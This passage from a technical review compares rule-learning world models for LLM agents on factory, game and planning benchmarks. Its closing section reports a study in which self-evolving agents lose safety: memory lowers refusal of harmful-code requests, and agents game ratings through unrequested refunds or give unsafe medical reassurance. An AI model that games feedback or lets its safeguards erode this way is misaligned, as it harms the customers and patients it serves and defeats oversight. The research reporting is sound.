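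The records of time and LLM use are also incomplete, so they don't show how much ANNEAL saves by avoiding repeated faults. The saving is small if a failed request returns an error at once and the agent can resend it, but it could be large if every failed attempt leaves a duplicate order that someone has to cancel.

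## What the rules still add when the LLM is stronger or has the same records

In many comparisons so far, such as the one between AGEL-Comp and its ReAct baseline, the agent with rules also had more experience. A fairer test gives an LLM-only agent the same records as text, so that any remaining gap comes from how each agent uses them. The choice of LLM matters too, because a rule that corrects a mistake GPT-4 makes doesn't help a newer model that wouldn't make it.

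### One set of records for every agent

Lee and colleagues came closest to this test in their study of OntoAct. They used two LLMs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and the stronger Terra. Most runs used Luna with reasoning turned off. Others used Luna with medium reasoning or Terra without reasoning.

In Mars, the records for each world were 200 transitions, grouped into 20 documents. The agents used them as follows:

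| Agent | What it does with the records |
|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing |
| ReAct with records | Retrieves up to five documents at the start and keeps them in its prompt |
| Reflexion | Writes a note on each document beforehand and retrieves up to three notes |
| IfR | Writes general rules in English and plans with the relevant ones |
| WALL-E | Writes Python rules and checks actions against them |
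| NeSyC | Writes a logic program and plans with it |
| OntoAct | Writes typed rules and checks actions against them |

Lee and colleagues didn't test an LLM-only agent that keeps all the records in its prompt, which would have been a useful comparison. The records would have fit, because when OntoAct learned its rules for a Mars world, the LLM read all of them in a single call of about 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words). ReAct with records gets at most a quarter of the documents, and it chooses them before it is clear what it will need.

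### Repairing a factory from old logs

In the factory benchmark Tacit-FLE, the agent takes over a simulated plant that makes one, two or four products and has one hidden fault. It can wait, or it can inspect, open, replace or refill a unit. The agent has 30, 60 or 75 turns, depending on the plant's size, and the episode ends early if it fixes the fault. Codes such as `mat-231` replace the names of materials, so the LLM can't rely on prior knowledge of Factorio.

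Lee and colleagues tested 104 faults in 45 plants, using three types of task:

- **Chain:** one log links a stoppage at machine B to a failure at A, and another links a stoppage at C to a failure at B. When C stops, the agent has to combine the logs and look upstream.
- **Conjunction:** the agent combines an old repair, a production plan and a current reading, as in the earlier case of `st-04` and `st-05`.
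- **Elimination:** the logs describe only other kinds of fault, so the agent has to rule those out.

The table gives the number of faults repaired with Luna, without reasoning. The last column is the average number of unsuccessful repairs per episode.

| Agent | Chain (44) | Conjunction (32) | Elimination (28) | All (104) | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5 | 22 | 21 | 48 | 11.3 |
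| ReAct with records | 9 | 19 | 18 | 46 | 14.1 |
| Reflexion | 6 | 12 | 15 | 33 | 15.7 |
| IfR | 13 | 29 | 26 | 68 | 12.7 |
| WALL-E | 4 | 10 | 17 | 31 | 11.1 |
| OntoAct | 31 | 32 | 25 | 88 | 2.0 |

NeSyC repaired nothing, because its planner rarely found a plan and the agent just waited.

OntoAct repaired 20 more faults than IfR, 18 of them in chain tasks. Storing each connection between machines as a separate fact probably helps in these tasks, because the agent can then follow the connections upstream. Retrieval may also have limited ReAct with records. The largest plants came with 60 to 72 documents, and the five it retrieved may not have included both logs it needed.

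The comparison is cleaner on the smallest plants, where the conjunction and elimination tasks came with at most five documents, so ReAct with records could have all of them in its prompt. It repaired 9 of the 15 faults in these tasks, ReAct without records repaired 11, and IfR and OntoAct each repaired 13. Extracting general rules seems to have helped more than reading the raw logs, and typed rules did no better than English ones, but 15 faults are too few to settle either point.

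### Fewer wrong repairs

The largest difference between OntoAct and the others is in failed repairs. In the simulation, a failed repair only uses up a turn, so an agent can succeed by replacing one unit after another until production recovers. In a real plant, a dozen unnecessary replacements would be expensive and perhaps dangerous.

OntoAct's verifier prevents much of this by requiring a confirmed explanation before a repair. Prompting an LLM-only agent to inspect units before replacing them might have some of the same effect. But OntoAct also made better proposals. In the medium-sized plants, the faulty unit was among the first three units it proposed replacing in 25 of 36 episodes, compared with 4 of 36 for IfR. These figures include proposals that the verifier rejected, so the difference isn't just due to filtering. OntoAct may still have gathered more evidence before making its proposals.

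The checks also discarded some correct explanations. Lee and colleagues followed 272 hypotheses in the medium-sized plants, and 28 of those hypotheses named the true fault. By the final turn, OntoAct had rejected 243 of the 244 wrong hypotheses and 8 of the 28 correct ones. It could often recover from rejecting a correct hypothesis, because several hypotheses may name the same unit.

A stronger LLM might be expected to need the rules less. Lee and colleagues ran five of the agents on the 36 faults in medium-sized plants under all three model settings. Each cell gives the number of faults repaired, with the average number of failed repairs in brackets:

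| Agent | Luna | Luna with reasoning | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19 (11.3) | 16 (9.0) | 19 (13.7) |
| ReAct with records | 19 (13.4) | 14 (11.4) | 20 (12.6) |
| Reflexion | 12 (15.4) | 19 (9.7) | 14 (10.5) |
| IfR | 24 (11.9) | 31 (9.8) | 24 (7.9) |
| OntoAct | 30 (2.4) | 35 (0.8) | 36 (0.4) |

Reasoning brought IfR within four faults of OntoAct, a gap that could be due to chance, but IfR still made about 13 times as many failed repairs. With Terra, OntoAct repaired every fault while IfR did no better than with Luna, so in this benchmark better LLMs made OntoAct's approach more useful.

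### A smaller advantage in Mars

The Mars results look different. The table shows the average score over the seven altered worlds, using the measure that favours hard achievements:

| Agent | Luna | Luna with reasoning | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 15.92% | 22.99% | 21.57% |
| ReAct with records | 10.64% | 15.23% | 16.48% |
| IfR | 9.57% | 20.60% | 18.86% |
| ReAct | 7.95% | 13.06% | 13.91% |
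| Reflexion | 7.33% | 12.91% | 12.09% |
| WALL-E | 6.47% | 9.93% | 7.79% |

NeSyC scored around 1% in every setting because overly strict rules often left its planner without a plan.

With Luna and no reasoning, giving ReAct the records raised its score by 2.7 percentage points, and OntoAct scored another 5.3 points higher. OntoAct earned a higher average reward too, 7.8 compared with 6.2. Lee and colleagues ran five random seeds in each world, and OntoAct's average reward over the seven worlds was higher with every seed, by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

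Turning on reasoning more than doubled IfR's score and cut OntoAct's lead over it from 6.4 points to 2.4. Their rewards were nearly equal, at 8.35 for OntoAct and 8.31 for IfR. Most of OntoAct's remaining lead in score came from the world with altered survival settings. Without that world, the average scores are 17.1% for OntoAct and 16.7% for IfR. Many rules in Mars are short, such as how much of a material a table requires, so a reasoning LLM may be able to apply them well enough without a program.

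These averages exclude the ordinary game, where common sense holds. In that game, plain ReAct scored 31.9% with Luna and OntoAct scored 29.7%, although OntoAct earned more reward. With reasoning, ReAct with records scored 68.3% and OntoAct scored 30.3%. Each agent played only five episodes, but the size of this gap suggests that the rules can lower the score of an LLM that already plays well.

### WALL-E falls behind plain ReAct

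WALL-E scored lower than ReAct in all three model settings, even though ReAct had no records. The gap was 1.5 points with Luna and 6.1 with Terra. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4, WALL-E 2.0 had easily beaten IfR on this measure.

The newer LLMs may explain part of the reversal, because a rule that wrongly blocks actions does more damage when the LLM's choices are better. But the WALL-E agent also changed. Its published code doesn't include the part for learning and playing in Mars, so Lee and colleagues assembled it from the paper, the prompts and the ALFWorld code. They also rebuilt NeSyC and adapted Reflexion to learn from records. Researchers know their own system best and have little reason to tune its competitors as carefully, so the comparison may favour OntoAct.

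The original WALL-E learned from its own mistakes as it played, but the rebuilt version learned from the 200 shared transitions before play began. OntoAct and IfR learned from the same transitions and kept their rules fixed during play. The Mars results therefore compare ways of storing and applying knowledge, and provide little evidence about repairing rules after a prediction error.

The rules an LLM happens to write can also affect the results more than the number of episodes suggests. In the world with altered task dependencies, OntoAct's average reward was 11.3 with Luna but only 5.7 with reasoning turned on. The standard deviation across the five episodes in each setting was only about 1.1. Each setting used its own LLM configuration both to learn the rules and to play, so the drop most likely came from a worse set of rules.

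OntoAct's hand-made schema also gives it an advantage, because it specifies which kinds of rule the LLM should look for, and the LLM-only agents had no such guide. Lee and colleagues don't report a run that puts OntoAct's finished rules into ReAct's prompt as text, with no verifier. Such a run could have tested the schema's value and measured how much checking contributes.

### Planning when the rules are already known

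ANNEAL and NeSyC leave planning to a program partly because earlier LLMs planned badly even when they had the correct rules. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested whether that is still true in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They gave LLMs full descriptions of the actions in PDDL, the standard planning language that ALFWorld uses, and asked for complete plans. The 360 new tasks covered eight types of problem, including stacking blocks, pushing boxes and delivering packages. The LLMs could not use tools, and a program verified every plan.

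Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. An action such as `drive` might become `xq7r`, but its preconditions and effects stayed the same. This makes no difference to an ordinary planner. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| | Familiar names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, the best ordinary planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
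| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Some of Gemini's success with random names may come from memory, because it often identified four of the eight problem types from their structure. But on the four types it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were random.

Names chosen to mislead do more harm than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained one LLM to invent names that make another LLM's plans fail. They report that planning performance dropped by more than 70%. The same weakness could affect an agent in a Mars world, where words like "lava" and "cow" are also misleading.

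The case for a separate planner is therefore weaker than it was when GPT-4 was the standard choice, but that for a verifier has changed less. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with familiar names, and an agent needs some way to recognize a bad plan before acting on it. A simple program can do this reliably when the rules are correct and complete, as they were here, but the agents in earlier sections have to learn their rules first.

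### Learning hidden rules by asking questions

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tests rule learning in a setting where common sense doesn't help. The agent has to identify a hidden automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For example, a two-state automaton could accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's.

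The agent can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct. Menaged and colleagues compared LLM agents on this task with classic algorithms that choose their questions systematically. The LLMs performed sharply worse on larger automata. Reasoning models did much better than non-reasoning models, but they still planned their questions poorly, combined the answers badly and proposed faulty automata. The classic algorithms were far more reliable and efficient.

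Those algorithms work because the symbols are known, the answers are always correct and the hidden machine never changes. A program that learns the rules of a booking system or a kitchen has none of these advantages. But the experiment suggests that an LLM agent can benefit from letting an algorithm do part of the learning, such as deciding which observation would best separate two hypotheses.

### Writing a program for an unfamiliar game

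ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as first-time human players.

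*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness for these games. A harness is the software around an LLM that manages its input, memory and tools. With Schema, the LLM decides what counts as an object, writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the LLM revises the program. This is essentially WorldCoder's loop, except that WorldCoder receives a list of objects.

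On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it. Schema reached 99% with the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Part of the improvement came from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning or a stronger model, and kept the better result.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that methods like WorldCoder's are insufficient when the right symbols and the goal are unknown and keep changing. Its agent forms hypotheses, writes a program and checks it by replaying past actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent completed 20 of the 25 games in the runs that *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) later analysed.

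An LLM can also win these games without an explicit program. Liu and colleagues collected runs with VISTA, a harness that stores what the agent has seen so that the LLM can retrieve it later. VISTA completed all 25 games with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The newer GPT-6 Astra completed 12 games in the standard set-up, where it could carry notes forward, and all 25 with an adapter that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. Good memory may therefore account for much of what Schema gains over an unaided LLM.

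### Correcting mistakes and forgetting correct rules

Liu and colleagues also traced the LLMs' conclusions about each game's rules. In 119 successful runs with Schema, OPINE-World and VISTA, they found 593 wrong conclusions that an LLM had accepted as true. The LLM later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. Successful runs probably overstate how often LLMs correct themselves, because an agent that doesn't correct a serious mistake is less likely to win. But the agents won without correcting the other 142 mistakes, presumably because those mistakes didn't affect their plans.

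LLMs also abandoned rules they had already worked out. With the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra later lost or distorted 55 of the 221 rules it had recognized, or about 25%. The figure was about 4% for Schema and OPINE-World, whose programs keep a rule until the LLM rewrites it, and 3% for Astra with the adapter. Preserving the LLM's reasoning may therefore protect a rule about as well as writing it into a program.

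Liu and colleagues warn against attributing these gaps to the harnesses. The runs used different models and budgets, and some published records show much less of the LLM's reasoning than others. With the adapter, Astra won every game, but only 41% of the relevant rules appeared clearly in its records.

### Calls, tokens and computing power

Even if text rules work as well as symbolic ones, symbolic rules may take fewer tokens to use. The table shows the average number of tokens (in thousands) per episode with Luna and no reasoning. It doesn't include the tokens used to learn the rules.

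| | ReAct | ReAct with records | IfR | WALL-E | OntoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit-FLE, small plants | 155 | 167 | 135 | 437 | 128 |
| Tacit-FLE, medium plants | 619 | 564 | 422 | 1,574 | 266 |
| Tacit-FLE, large plants | 1,204 | 1,404 | 1,039 | 2,541 | 309 |
| Mars, all eight worlds | 111 | 356 | 311 | 550 | 246 |

In the factories, OntoAct saves tokens mainly by finishing sooner. It needed 17 turns on average in the large plants, while ReAct needed 50. Each call also uses more tokens as an episode gets longer, because the LLM has to read a longer history.

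In Mars, plain ReAct used less than half as many tokens as OntoAct, partly because its episodes were shorter (199 steps versus 305). OntoAct used fewer tokens than the two LLM-only agents with the closest scores. With reasoning turned on, IfR earned almost the same reward as OntoAct, but OntoAct used 39% fewer tokens than IfR.

In ALFWorld, OntoAct made 13.7 LLM calls per task and used 32,000 tokens, compared with 28.8 calls and 48,000 tokens for WALL-E. WALL-E used nearly all the extra calls to predict the result of each action, which OntoAct's program checks without an LLM. Lee and colleagues ran no LLM-only agent in ALFWorld, so these figures don't show whether either system uses fewer calls or tokens than an agent that plans without rules.

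The number of tokens used to learn the rules varies much more. For one Mars world, OntoAct used 12,000 tokens, IfR 22,000, WALL-E about 1.1 million and NeSyC 3.8 million. For a large factory, OntoAct used 120,000 and IfR 34,000, but OntoAct's savings on the first fault made up the difference. These totals exclude the time people spent designing OntoAct's schema, which could be the largest part of the work in a new domain.

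When the rules are available, ordinary planners need far fewer computing resources than LLMs. Corrêa and colleagues ran the planners on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, and the planners typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 on a single task.

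## Failures in open-ended environments

In most tests so far, the objects and rules stayed fixed and the agent could recover from its mistakes. Open-ended environments can contain things the rule base cannot describe, their rules can change without notice, and some mistakes are permanent. An agent can also get stuck in a much simpler environment if one of its own rules is too strict.

### Rules that block their own correction

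When the verifier allows an action that fails, the agent sees the failure and can learn from it. But if a wrong rule leads the verifier to block an action that would have worked, the agent never makes the observation that would contradict the rule, so the rule stays in the world model.

A mistaken rule against an action can persist because it stops the agent from trying the action again. Suppose an action works 80% of the time, but it fails on the agent's first attempt and the agent adds a rule against it. Three more attempts would have a 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, chance of producing at least one success, but the agent never makes them, however often the occasion arises. If no rule forbids an action that fails 80% of the time and the agent wrongly expects it to work, three attempts have the same chance of exposing the mistake, and the agent makes them in the normal course of its work.

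If an agent learns 100 rules, of which five are too strict and five too lenient, it will tend to correct the lenient ones from experience but not the strict ones. The agent can therefore become more and more cautious even if its errors were evenly balanced at the start.

Hakim and colleagues describe a "structural ratchet" in ANNEAL, the office agent. Once the agent adds a valid precondition, it cannot easily repeat the failure that prompted the addition. The same ratchet would also keep an invalid precondition in place.

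### An agent that mostly waited

When Lee and colleagues ran their rebuilt version of NeSyC in Mars, the agent did nothing in 5,325 of its 6,326 turns (84%) across the seven altered worlds.

One cause was a rule from the world with altered terrain. It required the agent to own a certain tool, but it didn't limit this requirement to the action that needs the tool. The two constraints below illustrate the difference:

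```
:- not has(pickaxe, T).
:- action(mine(stone), T), not has(pickaxe, T).
```

The first constraint rules out every plan in which the agent is ever without a pickaxe, while the second rules out only mining stone without one. Because the agent starts the game with no tools, every plan violates the first constraint from the start, so the planner can't find a valid one.

When the program had no plan, it waited. The game never rejects a command to wait, and NeSyC revises its rules only after the environment rejects a command, so the program kept the faulty rule. In Choi and colleagues' original NeSyC, the agent likewise returns to learning only if an action it has executed fails.

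Waiting did not keep the agent safe in the terrain world, where all five episodes ended with no achievements and a reward of −0.9, which corresponds to losing nine health points. In the small and medium factories of Tacit-FLE, the agent waited in all 3,000 turns.

If a task is possible and the planner finds no plan, some rule is wrong or some fact is missing. The agent didn't use this clue, but it could treat the failure to find a plan as a prediction error and start a revision. For example, a program could remove one constraint at a time and check which removal makes a plan possible. In the illustration above, that would identify the first constraint without any risky actions.

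### Giving a blocked action another chance

A weighted rule lowers an action's predicted chance of success instead of forbidding the action. This helps only if the agent has no better option. If the rule lowers an estimate from 80% to 30% while another action offers 50%, the agent will always choose the other action, and it will learn no more about the penalized one than it would under a hard rule.

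Limited trials are more direct. The agent could ignore a rule on, say, 5% of the occasions when it applies. If the blocked action really works 80% of the time, the agent will see it succeed after 25 occasions on average, since 1 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 25. If the rule is right and the action always fails, the agent will have one unnecessary failure in every 20 occasions on average. This does little harm in ALFWorld, where a failed command uses up one step, but it could do much more when the agent is near a fire.

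WALL-E 2.0 and OntoAct carry out their last proposal even if the verifier has rejected it, so they sometimes test the verifier's rejections by accident. Neither makes good use of the result, because WALL-E 2.0's selection step doesn't penalize a rule for overturning a correct prediction, and OntoAct doesn't revise its general rules during a task.

Rules could also expire unless new evidence supports them. Nobody would have to work out which rule is wrong, but the agent would have to relearn the correct rules that expired. If 50 correct rules each expire once every 1,000 steps, relearning them could cause up to 50 avoidable failures in that time. It would make sense for rules about minor failures to expire quickly and rules about serious harm to last much longer.

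Looking often takes less effort than trying an action. When OntoAct's agent doesn't know whether a storage unit is empty, it can go and check, whereas the rebuilt NeSyC had no plan and stood still. But looking helps mainly with missing facts. If the agent wrongly believes that lava is deadly, it can't learn by looking that the lava is safe to walk on.

### Causes that the vocabulary can't express

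Suppose a hotel's booking service blocks corporate cards on 10% of dates, and the agent's vocabulary includes cards but not dates. The agent's records will contain corporate-card bookings that look identical, most of which worked and some of which failed. The agent can forbid corporate cards, which blocks nine good bookings for each bad one, or it can treat the failures as random and keep having them. It can't learn the right rule from any number of records, because its vocabulary can't express a rule about dates.

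OntoAct is limited by design to rules that fit a schema written by people. A program enforces this limit and also requires each rule to cite records that support it. Suppose a machine seems, from its maintenance logs, to stop only in cold weather. If the schema has no temperature reading, the program will reject that rule even if the LLM proposes it.

ANNEAL can lack necessary actions as well as vocabulary. Its patches only change existing operators, and Hakim and colleagues note that it can't build a new one for an entirely new kind of fault. If a hotel begins to demand a deposit, ANNEAL might correctly learn that `deposit_paid` is a precondition for booking, but it can't satisfy that precondition unless one of its operators can pay deposits.

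ANNEAL also can't apply one operator's patch to a similar operator. It stores each patch under a key computed from the operator's name, the format of its inputs and the field that the patch changes. If an airline and a rail company make the same change to their request forms, the agent has to fail at booking a flight and again at booking a train. If 30 operators depend on the same service, a single change to that service could make the agent fail 30 times, once with each operator.

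### Inventing new predicates

One way to extend a vocabulary is predicate invention. The simplest version defines the new predicate in terms of old ones:

```
blackout(D) :- in_december(D), weekend(D).
```

Defining a new word for a pair of conditions makes later rules shorter and easier to find. But the agent could already express the same distinction by writing out both conditions, so the new word doesn't help if the real cause lies outside the existing vocabulary. In that case, the agent has to find a new distinction in its raw observations.

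Robotics researchers have made some progress on this harder problem. *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* contrasts methods that assume the predicates are given with newer methods that discover them from a robot's interactions.

In the more recent line of work, *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict the effects of a robot's actions and derives symbols for both objects and actions from those predictions. For example, a ball that rolls when pushed and a box that slides might get different symbols, even if nobody gave the robot a word for "round". The system outperformed a standard learned controller on all the manipulation tasks tested. But so far its symbols describe only single objects, and it plans for one object at a time. It could not yet discover a relation such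 as "next to", which is needed in the example of the coin beside the fire.

### Finding a missing operator

Sometimes the vocabulary is sufficient but the agent lacks an action for a new object. Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, tackle this problem with a simulated robot arm. In one of their tasks, the robot can make coffee when the coffee pod is on the table, but this time the pod is in a closed drawer. None of the robot's operators deals with drawers, so its planner finds no plan. The system responds as follows:

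1. It describes the current state, the goal and the existing operators to an LLM, and asks for one missing operator that involves the new object. It asks five times and takes the most common answer, such as `open_drawer`.
2. A program fills in the preconditions from the facts that currently hold for the objects involved. The LLM supplies the effects and puts them in order, for example grasping the drawer and then opening it.
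3. The program replaces the particular drawer with a variable, so that the operator applies to any drawer.
4. A planner checks whether the goal is now within reach. If not, the system applies the operators it has, moves on to the resulting states and asks the LLM again. In the drawer task, it also needs `pick_up_from_drawer`.

The new operator describes what opening a drawer achieves but not how to move the arm. The robot learns the movement through reinforcement learning, using the operator's effects as successive goals. An LLM writes three candidate formulas for measuring progress towards each goal, and the system drops the worst-performing formula every 200,000 steps.

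Lu and colleagues compared the search for operators with random exploration, in which a learning agent had up to a million steps to reach any state from which the old planner could finish the task. They ran each method ten times per task:

| Task | New object | Successes with the LLM | Successes with random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Lid on the pot | 10 | 10 |
| Fitting a nut | Round peg holding the nut | 10 | 0 |
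| Making coffee | Box containing the pod | 10 | 0 |
| Making coffee | Closed drawer containing the pod | 7 | 0 |

Random exploration can knock a lid off a pot, but it is very unlikely to open a drawer and take out a pod. The LLM-based search took between 45 seconds and 11 minutes on average. After training, the new skills worked in 89% to 100% of attempts.

The system avoids NeSyC's deadlock because it starts learning when it has no plan. However, it depends on the LLM's common sense. LLMs know lids and drawers well, but in an environment as unfamiliar as Mars, the LLM might propose an operator that doesn't exist. Step 2 may also make an operator too strict, because some facts that happen to hold at the time will be irrelevant.

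Lu and colleagues assume that the existing predicates are enough to describe the new operator and that the robot can recognize what kind of object it has encountered. For instance, the robot must identify the drawer as a container and detect whether it is open. The simulator supplied these facts directly. Lu and colleagues leave predicate invention and tests on a physical robot to future work.

### When a correct rule goes out of date

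A rule can be right when the agent learns it and wrong a month later. If a locksmith changes a lock, the agent will soon fail to open it, and that prediction error shows that the rule is outdated. But if a hotel lifts its restriction on corporate cards, an agent that still follows the old rule never tries the card, so no prediction error occurs.

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) divides the response to such changes into three steps. The agent detects that something is new, characterizes it in terms of what it already knows, and accommodates it by changing how it makes decisions. The LLM-based agents described earlier mostly skip characterization and treat a change in the world as if their own model had been wrong before the change.

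When a prediction fails, the agent's old records are still good evidence if the agent was simply wrong, but they are misleading if the world has changed. Suppose a key has opened a door 200 times and then fails ten times in a row after someone changes the lock. The key has worked in 95% of all attempts, but in none of the last ten. Using only recent attempts reveals the change quickly, but it also makes the agent more likely to overreact to a run of bad luck.

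Strict tests can even keep the outdated rule in place. Wen and colleagues' program discards any rule that rules out a command that once worked. After the lock changes, the correct rule is that the old key fails. That rule contradicts 200 recorded successes, so the program would discard it unless someone removed the old records. NeSyC partly remedies this by giving more weight to examples from the current environment.

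### How WorldCloner notices a change

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces WorldCloner, a system that detects such changes without an LLM. Each of its rules consists of an action, an effect and a range of states in which the action has that effect. For example, moving forward might shift the agent by one square anywhere between columns 2 and 6. If the agent sees the same effect in column 7, WorldCloner widens the range. If the agent hits a wall in column 4, WorldCloner splits the range around that column and adds a rule for the exception.

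Once the rules predict well, WorldCloner stops learning and only checks for violations. If the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions keep failing in the same state, it treats the world as changed and resumes learning. In a test where a yellow key no longer opens the door, the old rule covers only that situation. Removing that situation from the rule leaves nothing, so WorldCloner deletes the rule.

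In Balloch and colleagues' grid worlds, actions don't fail at random, so two failures in a row are a good sign that the world has changed. If an action failed by chance 10% of the time, two consecutive failures would occur about once every 110 attempts, and the agent would keep raising false alarms. Waiting for three consecutive failures would reduce false alarms to about one every 1,110 attempts, but the agent would have to fail once more before detecting each real change.

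Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that has no world model, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural one. The table shows how many steps each system needed to adapt, averaged over three runs:

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
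| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single new observation, but it still needs many steps to adapt because a neural network chooses its actions. That network has to find a new solution and retrain, partly on steps simulated with the corrected rules. An agent that plans directly from its rules, as ANNEAL does, could use the correction immediately.

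Making lava safe opened a shortcut, but the old route around the lava still worked. DreamerV2's world model kept predicting that lava was dangerous, so the agent kept taking the old route and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the prediction. It still hadn't found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. DreamerV2 has no symbolic rules, but it failed in the same way as an agent with a false rejection.

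WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut because slight randomness in their choices eventually led them onto the lava, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react. A verifier that enforced the old rule would have kept them off the lava, and WorldCloner might then have missed the shortcut too. Balloch and colleagues conclude that agents need better ways to explore for changes off their usual path.

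Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*, consider new objects, agents and events that contradict what an agent knew. According to Lu and colleagues, when the planner in this kind of framework can't find a plan, the framework starts reinforcement-learning agents that explore until they reach a state from which the planner can continue. Checking for a failed plan search catches obstacles that the agent can see in advance, such as a lid on a pot, while WorldCloner catches changes that the agent runs into. Neither method would detect a new shortcut as long as the old plan still works.

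### Tests in which the world stays the same

Few evaluations of the LLM-based systems test for outdated rules. Lee and colleagues kept the mechanics fixed during interaction in all their environments and left revising knowledge as the world changes to future work. WALL-E 2.0's results in Mars have the same limit, because each altered world keeps the same rules throughout.

NeSyC and ANNEAL were tested under more change. In NeSyC's "high dynamic" setting, the preconditions of actions could change. Hakim and colleagues altered the services that ANNEAL calls, but in their stress tests the service never changed back, so a correct patch remained correct. They tested adaptation over at most 15 tasks and say they haven't yet tested changes that build up over several days. A useful further test would be to lift the block on corporate cards and measure how long ANNEAL keeps avoiding them.

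### Harm that the agent can't undo

An agent that learns from failure can repair its world model only after it has failed, and it may not survive the failure. When Balloch and colleagues changed the lava in their simulation from safe to deadly, stepping on it destroyed the agent, but the simulation then started a new episode. A robot that falls down a staircase may be too damaged to try again.

Fast learning reduces the number of accidents but can't prevent them all. Suppose an agent faces ten dangers that its rules don't cover, each arising independently in 1% of tasks. Even if it learns a perfect rule from every accident, it will have about six accidents on average in its first 100 tasks, because 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.3. It will have fewer if one accident can teach it a general rule that covers several dangers. An agent could also restrict itself to actions that have worked before, as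 in safe action model learning, but then it may be unable to handle anything new.

People can supply rules about known dangers in advance, but those rules need protection from being deleted during learning. WALL-E 2.0, for example, keeps only rules that correct wrong predictions in its records. If someone gave it a rule against walking into fires and the agent always obeyed, the records would contain no burns for the rule to explain, so the selection step would delete it. Automatic expiry would cause the same problem. Supplied rules also cover only the dangers that their writers thought of and that the agent can perceive.

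An agent can make some of its mistakes in simulation, where they do no damage. ANNEAL tests patches in a sandbox, and Lu and colleagues' robot practises new skills in a simulator. But a simulator includes a danger, such as fire that burns, only if someone has programmed it in. If the agent uses its own world model as the simulator, it can rehearse the dangers it knows but can't discover new ones. Balloch and colleagues similarly point out that agents that train in imagination can experience only what their world model contains.

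Human review can stop a dangerous action if the person sees it in time. ANNEAL's reviewers see proposed patches, which are created only after something has failed. To prevent the first accident, a person would have to review actions that the rules don't cover, and there may be many of them. In Mars, a reviewer would have had to check 80% of OntoAct's crafting and placing commands, because OntoAct had no explicit rule about materials for them. It would be more practical to review only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, but someone would have to identify those actions beforehand.

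### Learning that wears away safety

An agent may also become less safe as it gets better at its task, which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that retrain their own LLM, store memories, create tools or reorganize their workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent summarized strategies from its past work over three rounds and then used them as memory. Shao and colleagues tested it with requests for harmful code before and after it had this memory. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the underlying LLM hadn't changed.

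Another experiment gave LLMs a history of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, along with feedback on each case. The LLMs often picked up a shortcut that had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. In a medical case, an LLM reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average across the LLMs tested, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the same LLMs had no history. Shao and colleagues wrote the 40 histories by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often such shortcuts arise naturally.

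They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built up its own history. Its behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse by round 60. In between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

An instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average share of unsafe responses across the 40 hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

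Shao and colleagues didn't test a symbolic rule base, so their percentages don't carry over to the agents described here. Some of the mechanisms could. The refund shortcut is easy to write as a rule:

```
high_rating(C) :- refund(C).
```

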